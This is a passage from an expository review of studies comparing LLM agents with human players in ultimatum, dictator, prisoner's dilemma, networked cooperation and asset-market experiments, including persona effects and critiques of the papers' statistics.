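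| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33.1% | +27.2 | −12.8 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −1.8 (n.s.) | −71.6 | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +6.6 | +0.9 (n.s.) | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | +12.9 | −5.3 | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three kinds of offer. Some are near the rational benchmark, where the proposer keeps almost everything, and GPT-5 mini came closest to this on average. Others resemble what people usually offer. The third kind gives away well over half, as Mistral and the small Llama did on average.

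Most of the models moved between these groups as the conditions changed. The large Llama's average of 44 per cent looks human, but it gave nearly everything to another AI when it played for itself and advised users facing an AI to offer very little. Gemma's response to higher stakes depended on whether it was playing for itself or advising a user. According to the fitted regression, as the stakes rose from $10 to $10,000, its own offer to another AI fell from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, while the offer it recommended to a user facing an AI rose from about nothing to 86 per cent.

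For four of the six models, average offers fell as the stakes rose. Each tenfold increase in the stakes lowered the average offer by 5.1 points for DeepSeek and 5.5 for Mistral, both close to the human figure in the Indian experiment, and by 9 and 13 points for the two Llamas. GPT-5 mini's average offer hardly changed, and Gemma's rose by 5.7 points.

### Offers above half

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training models to be polite and helpful makes them give too much away. The models' own explanations often mention the risk that the other player might refuse instead. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI because this made a payment more likely. The abstract of the revised version of *How does AI Distribute the pie?* gives the risk of refusal as the first explanation for the altruistic offers.

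The advice maximises earnings only on the extreme assumption that the other player would refuse an even split more than four times in five. Offering $9 earns the user at most $1, while an even split earns $5 whenever the other player accepts it. Very generous offers can also be refused. According to CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of more than half, either because they disliked the inequality or because a large gift would create a debt.

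The reply format may have added to the problem. Agents had to fill in one amount to "keep" and another to "distribute", but the prompt also described the whole $10 as money "to distribute". An agent that therefore entered $10 under "distribute" and $0 under "keep" would look completely altruistic. This might explain some of the large Llama's offers, but not Mistral's advice, which clearly gave the $9 to the other player. A model's stated reasons are also weak evidence of what caused its choice, as Araujo and Uhlig acknowledge.

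### How much money the agents give up

Araujo and Uhlig compared what each proposer would earn with the most it could have earned. They assumed that a human responder accepts any offer of 25 per cent or more. For an AI responder, they used the same model's average answer as responder.

With $10 and a human responder, the best offer is then $2.50, which leaves the proposer $7.50. A proposer who offers $6 keeps $4 and forgoes 47 per cent of that $7.50. If the proposer offers $2, the responder refuses and the proposer forgoes all of it.

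These are the average shares the agents gave up when they played for themselves. DeepSeek's figure is 28 per cent, with no separate estimate for human responders.

| Model | AI responder | Human responder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 97% |

All five lost more with human responders, though the difference for the large Llama was negligible. GPT-5 mini's losses came from often offering people less than 25 per cent, which the calculation counts as refused, while the small Llama's came from offering far more than it needed to.

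GPT-5 mini's loss therefore depends heavily on the assumed threshold. If people accepted offers of 10 per cent, many of its offers would succeed. The Indian experiment suggests that the threshold should fall when the stakes are high, and few people would turn down $2,000 because the proposer was keeping $8,000. The abstract of the revised paper no longer mentions the forgone earnings.

When the agents advised human users, the pattern was less regular. Users who followed DeepSeek's advice would have forgone all the money against an AI but only 31 per cent against a human. DeepSeek told users to offer an AI about 10 per cent at every stake. As the AI responder, it demanded more than that on average, so it recommended offers it would have refused.

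### Why the partner's identity might matter

Telling an agent that its partner is human changes what it knows but not the payoffs. For a proposer who cares only about money, this information matters only if humans and AIs accept different offers. If people refuse small offers and an AI accepts anything, such a proposer should offer people more. Four of the six models made higher average offers to humans, which could therefore come from concern for people or from a prediction of what they will accept. A dictator game with human and AI recipients would help separate these explanations, because neither recipient could refuse. Gemma offered people much less, which fits neither explanation well.

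The responder's role gives a cleaner test because the responder moves last, so expectations about refusal can't explain its choices. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, whoever made it. Yet describing the proposer as human raised the small Llama's minimum acceptable offer by about 13 points and lowered the large Llama's by 15.

People also treat AI partners differently, but the effects are small. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant. People offered 4.81 out of 10 when a human would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would, a difference of about 3 percentage points, compared with 7 to 27 points for the models that favoured humans. As responders, people demanded 4.12 from a human proposer and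 4.17 from ChatGPT.

The comparison is imperfect because a real person received the money in both of Dvorak and colleagues' conditions, whereas the AI responder in Araujo and Uhlig's prompts was playing for itself. A model could reasonably conclude from those prompts that nobody would benefit from a generous offer. *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes and Hanaki, 2024) tested this difference with people. Participants generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human.

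Social norms may explain some of the difference in people. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked representative samples in Britain and the United States how appropriate various choices were. Participants judged dictator splits less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did, although the most common answer stayed the same.

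### Are newer or reasoning models closer to people?

How closely a model's offers match people's depends on which people it is compared with. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4's average offer was 6 percentage points from the Indian villagers' average, while GPT-5's was 28 points away. But GPT-5 was closer to the usual human average of 40 per cent, differing by about 5 points compared with GPT-4's 17 or so. Similarly, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was further from the villagers than Gemini 1.5 Pro was, but it almost exactly matched the usual average.

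GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strategic gap, raising their offers when the responder could refuse, while the next-oldest OpenAI and Google models in the experiment did not. GPT-3.5 also had the gap, so OpenAI's models did not improve steadily. Anthropic's two models date from the same autumn, but Opus had a clear gap and Sonnet had none.

Models that reason before answering can still offer very different amounts. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reason first and behaved strategically, but their average offers ranged from 4 to 45 per cent. Kimi K1.5, which its developer also presented as a reasoning model, had the largest gap in the wrong direction.

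In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five offered 30 to 47 per cent on average, and none showed the extreme behaviour of the earlier six models. They offered humans 4 to 25 points more than they offered AIs, and gave up 25 to 63 per cent of the possible earnings. Gu concludes that successive rounds of training have made models behave as if they were human. But most of Araujo and Uhlig's models were small enough to run on a laptop, while Gu tested large commercial products, so the difference could be due to size, age or training. Contamination could also produce offers in this range.

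## Agents given measured personality traits

Most of the personas described so far were single adjectives, such as "selfish". An adjective leaves the model to decide how selfish to be, towards whom, and how much of its own payoff to give up for it. It also gives researchers no particular group of people to compare the agent with.

Psychologists measure personality with questionnaires. A *validated scale* is one they have tested to check that its questions measure a consistent trait and that its scores predict behaviour. Researchers can have people fill in the questionnaire and play a game, describe the same scores to agents playing that game, and compare the choices of people and agents with the same score.

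One such scale measures the *Dark Factor of Personality*, or D, the tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense and to justify doing so. D is what narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and similar traits have in common.

### What personality predicts in people

Personality has a modest effect on how people play. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of six games, including the dictator game, the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. Across 51 traits, the average correlations with generous or cooperative behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. A trait with a correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation between players.

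Results also differ between experiments. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) summarises two that used the *Big Five*, the standard set of broad traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Lönnqvist and colleagues found that personality predicted choices in a prisoner's dilemma only when real money was at stake, and that open, emotionally stable people cooperated more. Kagel and McGee found that agreeableness strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated dilemma.

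Responders in the ultimatum game are especially hard to predict. If a proposer keeps €32 and offers €8, a greedy responder takes the €8, but a spiteful one gives it up to cost the proposer €32. D includes both greed and spite, so a higher D score could make a responder more likely to accept or more likely to reject. In data from 4,166 people in Germany, spite outweighed greed, and people with higher D scores rejected more unfair offers. They also made fewer fair offers.

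### Seventeen models at five levels of selfishness

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same game as those 4,166 people. A proposer either split €40 evenly or kept €32. A responder accepted or rejected the €32/€8 split. The people, like the agents, had played for imaginary money, which makes the comparison closer than most. But they had volunteered on a website offering free assessments of dark personality, so they were not a random sample.

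The agents ran on 17 openly available models with between 1 and 20 billion parameters, all small by current standards. Each model played at five levels of D and once without a persona:

17 models × 6 conditions × 1,000 agents × 2 temperatures × 2 roles = 408,000 decisions

The prompt included an explanation of what D measures, the agent's score from 1 to 5 and a short description. An agent at level 1 was described as putting fairness before personal gain, and one at level 5 as "ruthlessly" pursuing its own interests. The agents were assigned their scores, whereas the people's scores were measured with a questionnaire.

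| D level | Agents making a fair offer | Agents accepting the unfair offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least selfish) | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 (most selfish) | 17% | 75% |

People's fair offers fell from 90 per cent at the lowest level of D to 34 per cent at the highest. The agents' fair offers fell by about a third more. When people were responders, their acceptance rate fell by 76 percentage points over the same range. The agents' acceptance rate rose and then fell, ending slightly higher than it began.

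Ferraz and colleagues also express these effects as odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation in D. For fair offers, the ratio is 0.51 in people and 0.22 in agents, so the increase would lower an 80 per cent chance of making a fair offer to about 67 per cent for a person and 46 per cent for an agent. For accepting the unfair offer, the ratios are 0.40 and 1.20, which would change an 80 per cent chance to about 61 per cent for a person and 83 per cent for an agent.

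The odds ratios probably overstate how much more sensitive the agents' offers are to D than people's offers are. The agents were spread evenly over the five levels of D, while most people seem to have scored near the bottom, since 81 per cent of their offers were fair. One standard deviation is therefore likely to be a larger difference in D for the agents than for the people.

The same difference distorts the overall averages. Agents with a persona made fair offers 49 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for people, and Ferraz and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents are more selfish. But two-fifths of these agents were told to be very selfish. As responders, the agents accepted 80.0 per cent of unfair offers and people accepted 81.0 per cent, which is not a statistically significant difference. This match also depends on the agents being spread evenly across the levels. If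 most of them had been at levels 1 and 2, they would have made fair offers about as often as people and accepted unfair offers less often.

The models also differed greatly. Five accepted every unfair offer at every level of D, while one accepted only 20 per cent overall. D explained 37 per cent of the variation in proposers' choices. For responders' choices, D explained only 4 per cent and the underlying model explained 42 per cent.

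A smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, with 200 decisions per model in each role, gave more extreme results. As proposers, both models always made the fair offer at levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3 to 5, although level 3 describes someone who balances their own interests with other people's. GPT-5.1 accepted every unfair offer, whatever its persona.

### Surface heuristics

Ferraz and colleagues conclude that agents approximate people's strategic behaviour only where "surface-level heuristics suffice". One such heuristic, or simple rule, is to choose the option that sounds most like the description in the prompt. This works for proposers, because an even split sounds fair and an 80:20 split sounds selfish, but fails for responders, because a ruthless person might accept the money or reject it to punish the proposer. To choose as people do, an agent would need something like the spite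 that outweighs greed in people with high D scores.

The agents' written justifications changed with the persona in both roles. Between levels 1 and 5, the share that mentioned fairness fell from 89 to 9 per cent, and the share that mentioned gain rose from 30 to 73 per cent. Ferraz and colleagues infer that the models process the persona and reason accordingly, but that something in their training stops responders from acting on it. This inference is weakened by the prompt, which asked for the decision before the justification. In a model that does not reason before answering, the justification cannot have influenced the choice.

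They also suggest that personality matters less when the payoffs are explicit, as in the choice between €8 and nothing. But people faced the same explicit choice, and D predicted their behaviour more strongly when they were responders than when they were proposers. If explicit payoffs do weaken the effect of personality, they do so only in the agents.

Ferraz and colleagues also gave five of the models stronger persona descriptions, telling responders with low D to punish greed and those with high D that €8 is better than nothing. The correlation between D and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46, but all five models' acceptance rates moved further from the human rates. They present this as a trade-off between making agents sensitive to personality and making them humanlike.

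A simpler explanation is that the stronger prompts described the reverse of what people do, since the human correlation was −0.31, and the agents followed them. The paper's introduction contains the same mistake, stating that people with high D scores accept unfair offers more readily. With the original descriptions, these five models had almost matched the human correlation, so the failure is not universal. They were not a random selection, though, since they included the two that most resembled human responders. A stronger prompt that described the spite of people with high D scores would be a better test.

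### Roles for GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested whether a model can follow a description of someone's motives when playing a game over several rounds. They used three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo released between March and November 2023, which are now very old. Their personas were not based on a validated scale. Each was a one-sentence role, such as a diplomatic negotiator for a cooperative agent or a shrewd businessperson for a selfish one.

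Phelps and Russell used five groups of roles, with three descriptions in each. They combined every description with 30 random variations in presentation, such as capital letters or different labels for the options, to create 450 simulated participants. Each participant played a six-round prisoner's dilemma against four computer partners and also played a dictator game.

| Role | Cooperation in the dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
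|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The order is sensible in both games, even though the prompts told every agent to earn as much money as possible. The roles mattered more in the dictator game, where agents have no partner's behaviour to consider. About a tenth of the dilemma games are missing because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer. This affected 15 per cent of games in the control group but only 4 per cent in the cooperative group.

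Phelps and Russell expected cooperative agents to show *conditional reciprocity*, cooperating with partners who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who don't. Two of the four partners never changed their move. The other two copied the agent's previous move, but one opened with cooperation and the other with defection. The cooperative agents did cooperate more with the copier that opened by cooperating than with the one that opened by defecting.

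But they did not distinguish between the copier that opened by defecting and the partner that always defected. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate in one round of six against the constant defector, but in three of six against the copier, because the copier returns each cooperative move. Its odds of cooperating with the defector would be 20 per cent of its odds with the copier. For cooperative agents on the March 2023 version, the figure was 92 per cent. Phelps and Russell describe the agents as more forgiving than expected. The agents may also have reacted mainly to the partner's first move and missed that the copier was responding to them.

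Agents in other roles reciprocated without being told to. With the two older versions, selfish agents cooperated more with cooperative partners, although Phelps and Russell had predicted that they would defect consistently. Altruistic agents on the November version cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time with every type of partner, close to the unconditional kindness in their description. The results supported three of the ten hypotheses, partly supported four and contradicted three. No people took part in the experiment.

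### Newer models and the Big Five

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, extended this work to newer models and a validated scale. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a Big Five questionnaire, then had them play repeated dilemmas with and without their own scores in the prompt. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, reports that the models cooperated more when the prompt included the scores. If the questionnaire had measured something that already governed the models' play, telling them their scores should have changed little, so the profile text itself seems to affect how they play.

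The researchers then set one trait at a time to its highest or lowest value. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect on cooperation in all three models, and the other traits had little effect. The older models became easier to exploit as they became more cooperative. The newer ones stayed cooperative with partners who reciprocated and became cautious with those who did not. This selectivity is the main advance on Phelps and Russell's results, in which cooperative agents distinguished only crudely between partners.

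Agreeableness also stands out in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), where agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a space and played with their neighbours. The correlation between agreeableness and cooperation was 0.55, about twice the largest average correlation in Thielmann and colleagues' review of studies of people.

Finer control over the persona may reduce such exaggeration. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) describes a method that moves an agent gradually between two opposite trait descriptions. In the dictator game, the effects of three traits ranked in the same order of strength as in human studies. The result does not show how such an agent would respond to another player.

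### How a persona can fail

A persona may have *no effect*. GPT-5.1, for example, accepted every unfair offer at all five levels of D. According to *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), telling agents in teams to be more agreeable changed almost nothing, while telling them to be less agreeable had large effects, probably because training had already made the models about as agreeable as a prompt can make them. A missing effect is a failure only if the trait affects people's choices. If openness barely changes an agent's cooperation, for instance, the agent may be roughly matching people.

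The effect may instead be exaggerated, as when GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 switched from always fair to never fair between levels 2 and 3. In Han and colleagues' rescaled dilemma, some personas had the opposite of the intended effect. An average over the whole population can completely hide exaggeration. For example, if kind people cooperate 70 per cent of the time and selfish people 30 per cent, while kind agents always cooperate and selfish agents never do, then with equal numbers of each, both populations cooperate 50 per cent of the time. Reporting the rate for each persona would show the exaggeration, as well as any persona that had no effect.

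An agent can have the right average and still respond wrongly to the other player. For example, a person with a cooperative personality might cooperate in five rounds of six with a cooperator and one of six with a defector, while an agent given the same personality cooperates in three of six with either. If they meet both types of partner equally often, their cooperation rates are the same, but only the agent is easy to exploit. Phelps and Russell could detect the weak reciprocity of their cooperative agents only because they reported results separately for each partner. In the ultimatum game, the acceptance rates of 80 and 81 per cent were nearly identical even though the most selfish players responded to unfairness in opposite ways. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025), personas built from survey data improved responders more than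 proposers, so whether an agent responds wrongly to the other player may depend on what its persona contains.

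## Large groups: a networked dilemma with over a thousand people, and an asset market

When agents respond to other players differently than people do, the effects can spread through a large group, because everyone reacts to what others did before. The three-player public goods games described earlier were too small to show much of this. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) tested more than 600 agents at a time, using the rules and networks of an experiment on Spanish school students.

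### The students' experiment

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 play a repeated dilemma online. Of these, 625 played on a *lattice*, a square grid whose opposite edges join up so that everyone has four neighbours. The other 604 played on a *heterogeneous network*, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In each round, a student chose one of two colours, and that choice applied to all their neighbours. These were the points a student earned from each neighbour:

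| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Student cooperates** | 7 | 0 |
| **Student defects** | 10 | 0 |

A student with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earned 21 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting. If all four neighbours defected, the student earned nothing either way. This is called a weak dilemma because a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting.

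Earlier computer simulations, in which players copied their most successful neighbour, had predicted a lot of cooperation, especially on heterogeneous networks. But the students' cooperation fell quickly from about 60 to 40 per cent and then slowly to about 30 per cent, with almost identical curves on the two networks. After 51 rounds, the same students played 59 more as a control, in which the software reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round. Cooperation was low from the start of the control, where punishing a defector is pointless because the defector will probably be somebody else's neighbour in the next round.

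The students' choices depended on their own last move as well as their neighbours'. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this *moody conditional cooperation*. According to the lines they fitted to the lattice data, a student who had just cooperated did so again 46 per cent of the time if no neighbour had cooperated and 58 per cent if all four had. After defecting, the student cooperated 35 per cent of the time if no neighbour had cooperated and 20 per cent if all four had. The neighbours' earnings did not affect the students' choices.

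A computer made about a tenth of the moves recorded as human, choosing for students who took longer than 20 seconds. It repeated the student's previous move nine times out of ten, so the recorded rate at which people stick to a choice is slightly too high.

### One model chosen from nine

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families. Two were copies of Llama 3.1 with altered safety training. Cooperation rates on the lattice differed markedly across all nine models, and the altered copies behaved differently from the originals.

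A version of Meta's Llama 4 matched the students most closely, cooperating 29 per cent of the time against their 37 per cent. Qwen3 32B was the second-closest match and cooperated more than any other model. If closeness refers to average cooperation, Qwen must have cooperated more than about 45 per cent of the time, and the other seven models less than Llama 4.

The researchers then used Llama 4 for the main comparison, which included the lattice data they had used to select it. This makes the agreement look stronger than it is. If nine models had cooperation rates drawn at random between 0 and 100 per cent, the chance that at least one would come as close to the students' average as Llama 4 did would be about 78 per cent. The heterogeneous network and the two controls are fairer tests because the researchers did not use them to choose the model.

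The agents' instructions closely followed the students', with some differences. Green always meant cooperation for the agents, whereas the students' colours were random. The agents were also told, falsely, that their neighbours were human, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this substantially affected behaviour. After the first round, each prompt described only the previous round, while the students could remember all the earlier ones.

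### Similar averages, narrower spread

The table shows the average cooperation rate in each condition, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| Condition | Students | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Heterogeneous network | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, neighbours reshuffled | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Heterogeneous, neighbours reshuffled | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

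The agents' cooperation also fell early and then levelled off. With fixed neighbours, their curves for the two networks overlapped, as the students' had. But when neighbours were reshuffled, the agents cooperated 12 percentage points more on the heterogeneous network than on the lattice, compared with a gap of 3 points for the students.

Cooperation can fall early and then level off in any population that follows a fixed rule and starts above its long-run rate. For example, if players start at 60 per cent cooperation and follow the students' fitted lines, the rate falls to about 42 per cent in the next round, then 38, then 37, and hardly changes after that. The students' slow decline in later rounds is more informative. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute it to people gradually switching to defection, and agents that see only the last round cannot learn from many disappointing rounds.

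The students' and agents' cooperation rates differed much more in spread than in average. Some students almost never cooperated and a few did so in more than 70 per cent of rounds, but most agents on the lattice cooperated in close to 29 per cent. If all 625 agents had cooperated independently with a probability of 29.1 per cent in each of the 51 rounds, chance alone would have given their cooperation rates a standard deviation of √(0.291 × 0.709 / 51), or about 0.064. The actual standard deviation was 0.069, so the agents differed from each other only slightly more than they would have by chance.

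On the heterogeneous network, the agents' spread of 0.148 nearly matched the students'. But agents with 2 neighbours receive quite different prompts from agents with 16, so copies of one model can behave differently there without having different dispositions. The number of neighbours had no clear effect on the students' cooperation. When neighbours were reshuffled, the agents' spread fell to 0.089 while the students' rose, which suggests that much of the agents' spread came from their fixed surroundings.

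Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared the full distributions with the *Wasserstein distance*. This is the average gap between the cooperation rates of students and agents when both groups are ranked from least to most cooperative and paired by rank. On the lattice, the distance was 0.101. A simulated population of identical coins, weighted to match the students' average, was closer to the students, at 0.085. The coins were also closer than the agents on the heterogeneous network and in the lattice control, but farther away in the heterogeneous control.

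The researchers seem mistaken to infer from the coins' score on the lattice that independent variation around one average largely explains how the students differed. The coins' cooperation rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.067, compared with 0.170 for the students, so a distance of 0.085 means the coins also matched the students poorly.

Changing the persona made little difference. The main results came from agents told that they were high school students. Other agents were told their gender, taken from the original participants' data, or both facts. On the lattice, the agents' cooperation in a given round typically differed from the students' by 9.8 points with the student persona, 10.4 with gender and 11.0 with both. None of these personas specifies how cooperative a person is, so they're a weak test of whether personas can add variety. Giving each agent a random temperature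 between 0 and 2 didn't add much variety either. Qwen's agents also varied less than the students, so this lack of variety is not limited to Llama 4.

### How the agents reacted to their neighbours

The later part of the paper compares the decision rules of agents and students. For each share of cooperating neighbours, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how often players cooperated next, separately for those who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. The table shows the typical difference (root mean square) between agents and students, in percentage points.

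| Condition | After defecting | After cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 23.7 | 39.7 |
| Heterogeneous network | 17.7 | 35.5 |
| Lattice, neighbours reshuffled | 4.6 | 34.1 |
| Heterogeneous, neighbours reshuffled | 10.7 | 21.7 |

An error of 40 points is very large for a probability, and it occurs on the lattice, the condition used to select the model. The agents reacted to their neighbours, but often more steeply than the students, and their responses did not consistently follow a straight line. On the lattice, the agents' response after defecting sloped in the opposite direction to the students'. The curves were nearly the same in 20 repeated runs, so an unlucky run can't explain the mismatch.

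The agents also seem to have lacked the students' moodiness. Students on the lattice repeated their previous move 64.0 per cent of the time and agents 57.9 per cent. In a population with a roughly stable cooperation rate, about as many players switch from cooperation to defection as switch back. Combining this with the average cooperation rates gives an estimate of how often players cooperated after each kind of move:

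| | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 51% | 28% |
| Agents | 28% | 30% |

Students were much more likely to cooperate if they had just cooperated, but for agents this made almost no difference overall. Agents had the opposite problem in the rescaled dilemma, where those running on Qwen or Grok often made the same choice in all ten rounds.

### Why the decision rule matters

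The decision rule matters most when something changes. Imagine three large populations in which *m* is the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the previous round:

- *Steady* players cooperate with probability 0.4, whatever their neighbours do.
- *Followers* cooperate with probability 0.1 + 0.75*m*.
- *Contrarians* cooperate with probability 0.6 − 0.5*m*.

All three populations settle at 40 per cent cooperation. For followers, for example, 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.4. Over a long game, every individual also cooperates about 40 per cent of the time, so you could not distinguish the populations by comparing individual averages.

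Now suppose that a government pays a quarter of the players to cooperate in every round, and that these players are spread evenly through the population. If the remaining followers cooperate at rate *x*, then *x* = 0.1 + 0.75(0.25 + 0.75*x*), which gives about 66 per cent. The same calculation for the other populations gives:

| Population | Before | Unpaid players, after | Everyone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
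| Steady | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| Followers | 40% | 66% | 74% |
| Contrarians | 40% | 35% | 51% |

A researcher who used follower agents to simulate steady people would match the original average exactly but wrongly predict a large benefit to the unpaid players. The same calculation with the students' fitted lines suggests that the unpaid students' cooperation would barely change, from about 37 to 36 per cent. This assumes that the students would keep to the same rule after the change, which they might not.

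Suri and Watts (2010) tried interventions of this kind on real people in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*. Groups of 24 people played a public goods game on various networks, and some games included artificial players who always contributed everything or nothing. The positive effects of cooperation spread only to direct neighbours. Among LLM agents that reacted too strongly to their neighbours, these effects could spread much further. Repeating the experiment with agents would test their decision rules more directly than comparing cooperation rates in a game without such interventions.

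### Adding random players

A few students in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment showed some signs of playing without a stable strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the agents with players who chose at random, cooperating half the time. On the lattice, the correlation between the agents' and students' cooperation over time rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and that between their round-to-round changes from 0.28 to 0.47. The typical gap between their cooperation rates in a given round grew slightly, from 9.8 to 10.9 points.

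The individual distributions moved closer to the students' in three of the four conditions and slightly further away on the heterogeneous network. The error in the lattice agents' response after cooperating fell from 39.7 to 25.5 points, but these agents still followed a different decision rule from the students.

The error after cooperating shrank as the researchers replaced more agents with random players, falling to only 3.5 points when 90 per cent of players were random. Students who had just cooperated did so again about half the time, as random players do, so adding random players reduces this error even if no student ever chose at random. This suggests a less interesting explanation than the paper's cautious interpretation that noise matters in human cooperation. With 60 per cent random players, the typical gap in a given round was 4.9 points, half the gap with agents alone.

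### A share worth 14

Groups of agents can also produce different overall results from groups of people. Economists have long used laboratory markets to study *bubbles*, in which the price of an asset rises far above what it is worth and then usually crashes. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Camerer and colleagues (2025) ran such a market with six models and compared the results with those of 19 human markets with 342 participants in total.

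Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 rounds, cash earns 5 per cent interest and a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability. After the last round, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14, so a share bought for 14 earns as much on average as the same amount of cash. The share's *fundamental value* is therefore 14 throughout. A trader who buys at 28 gives up 1.4 of interest each round for an average dividend of 0.7, and loses another 14 if they still hold the share at the end.

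Traders submit offers to buy or sell, and the software sets the single price at which the most shares change hands. Paying 28 for a share can still make sense for someone who expects to sell it at 35 a few rounds later. So a bubble can grow even among traders who know the fundamental value, if enough of them expect others to pay more.

The agents ran on models from 2024 or earlier, which are now several generations old. In most markets, every trader used the same model, and in others different models competed. These are the prices in the human and single-model markets:

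| Traders | Average price | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.3 | 16.4 | 12–102 |
| Grok 2 | 18.2 | 2.1 | 14–22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.5 | 0.9 | 14–20 |
| Mistral Large | 15.2 | 2.1 | 12–20 |
| GPT-4o | 14.9 | 0.9 | 14–20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.7 | 1.0 | 13–20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.4 | 2.0 | 7–20 |

People's prices averaged more than twice the fundamental value, while no model's price exceeded 22. Henning and colleagues describe the agents as "textbook-rational". Prices in the mixed markets also generally stayed near 14.

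That description fits Claude and GPT-4o best. Mistral's prices rose modestly and then crashed below 14, which resembles a small human bubble. Gemini's fell below 14, then recovered as the buyback approached. GPT-3.5's prices rose without crashing, and trading almost stopped near the end, when people usually trade more. Yet GPT-3.5's prices had the highest published correlation with the average human price over time, at 0.49. The correlation can be fairly high even when a market reproduces the rise of a bubble but not the crash.

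The size of GPT-3.5's bubble is unclear. Henning and colleagues report a mean squared distance of 26.4 from the fundamental value of 14, which implies that prices were typically about 5 units away from it, but their table of prices implies less than 3. Both figures are far below the human one, which is about 24 when calculated from the mean squared distance.

The instructions may have helped keep the agents' prices low. The prompt included two warnings that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might pay back only 14, and the agents received the prompt every round. People heard a similar warning in an instruction video, although the buyback price stayed on their screens. They also had only 20 seconds to place their orders. Removing the repeated warnings, or leaving agents to work out the fundamental value from the dividends and interest, would show how much the prompt lowered their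 prices.

### Variety among traders

The agents' final portfolios were more alike than people's. Variance in portfolio value was lowest among GPT-4o's traders, at 22.8, and highest among Mistral's, at 50.0. Henning and colleagues interpret the small differences as a sign that agents used less varied strategies than people.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because stable prices make portfolios similar in value whatever the traders do. At a constant price of 14, a trader who sells everything and one who buys as much as possible earn the same return on average. In a bubble, the seller might sell four shares at 40 each, while the buyer might be left holding shares that pay back 14 each. Comparing the orders that traders submitted would better test whether their strategies differed.

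The forecasts have a similar problem. Most of the models predicted future prices in their own markets more accurately than people did in theirs, but the models' prices hardly moved, which made them easy to predict. For forecasts ten rounds ahead, the errors had a standard deviation of 25.4 in the human markets and 3.0 or less in every market with only one model. GPT-3.5 was an exception to the models' accuracy, because its agents predicted a bubble that their own trading did not produce. They expected the price ten rounds later to average 25.3, but it averaged 16.5.

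A lack of variety could still help explain why large bubbles did not form. If every trader runs on a model that stays close to 14, no trader has a reason to expect a buyer at 30. Mixing the models in one market did not produce large bubbles either, but this is a limited test because each model stayed fairly close to 14 on its own. In the networked dilemma, by contrast, agents could roughly match the human average without much variety.

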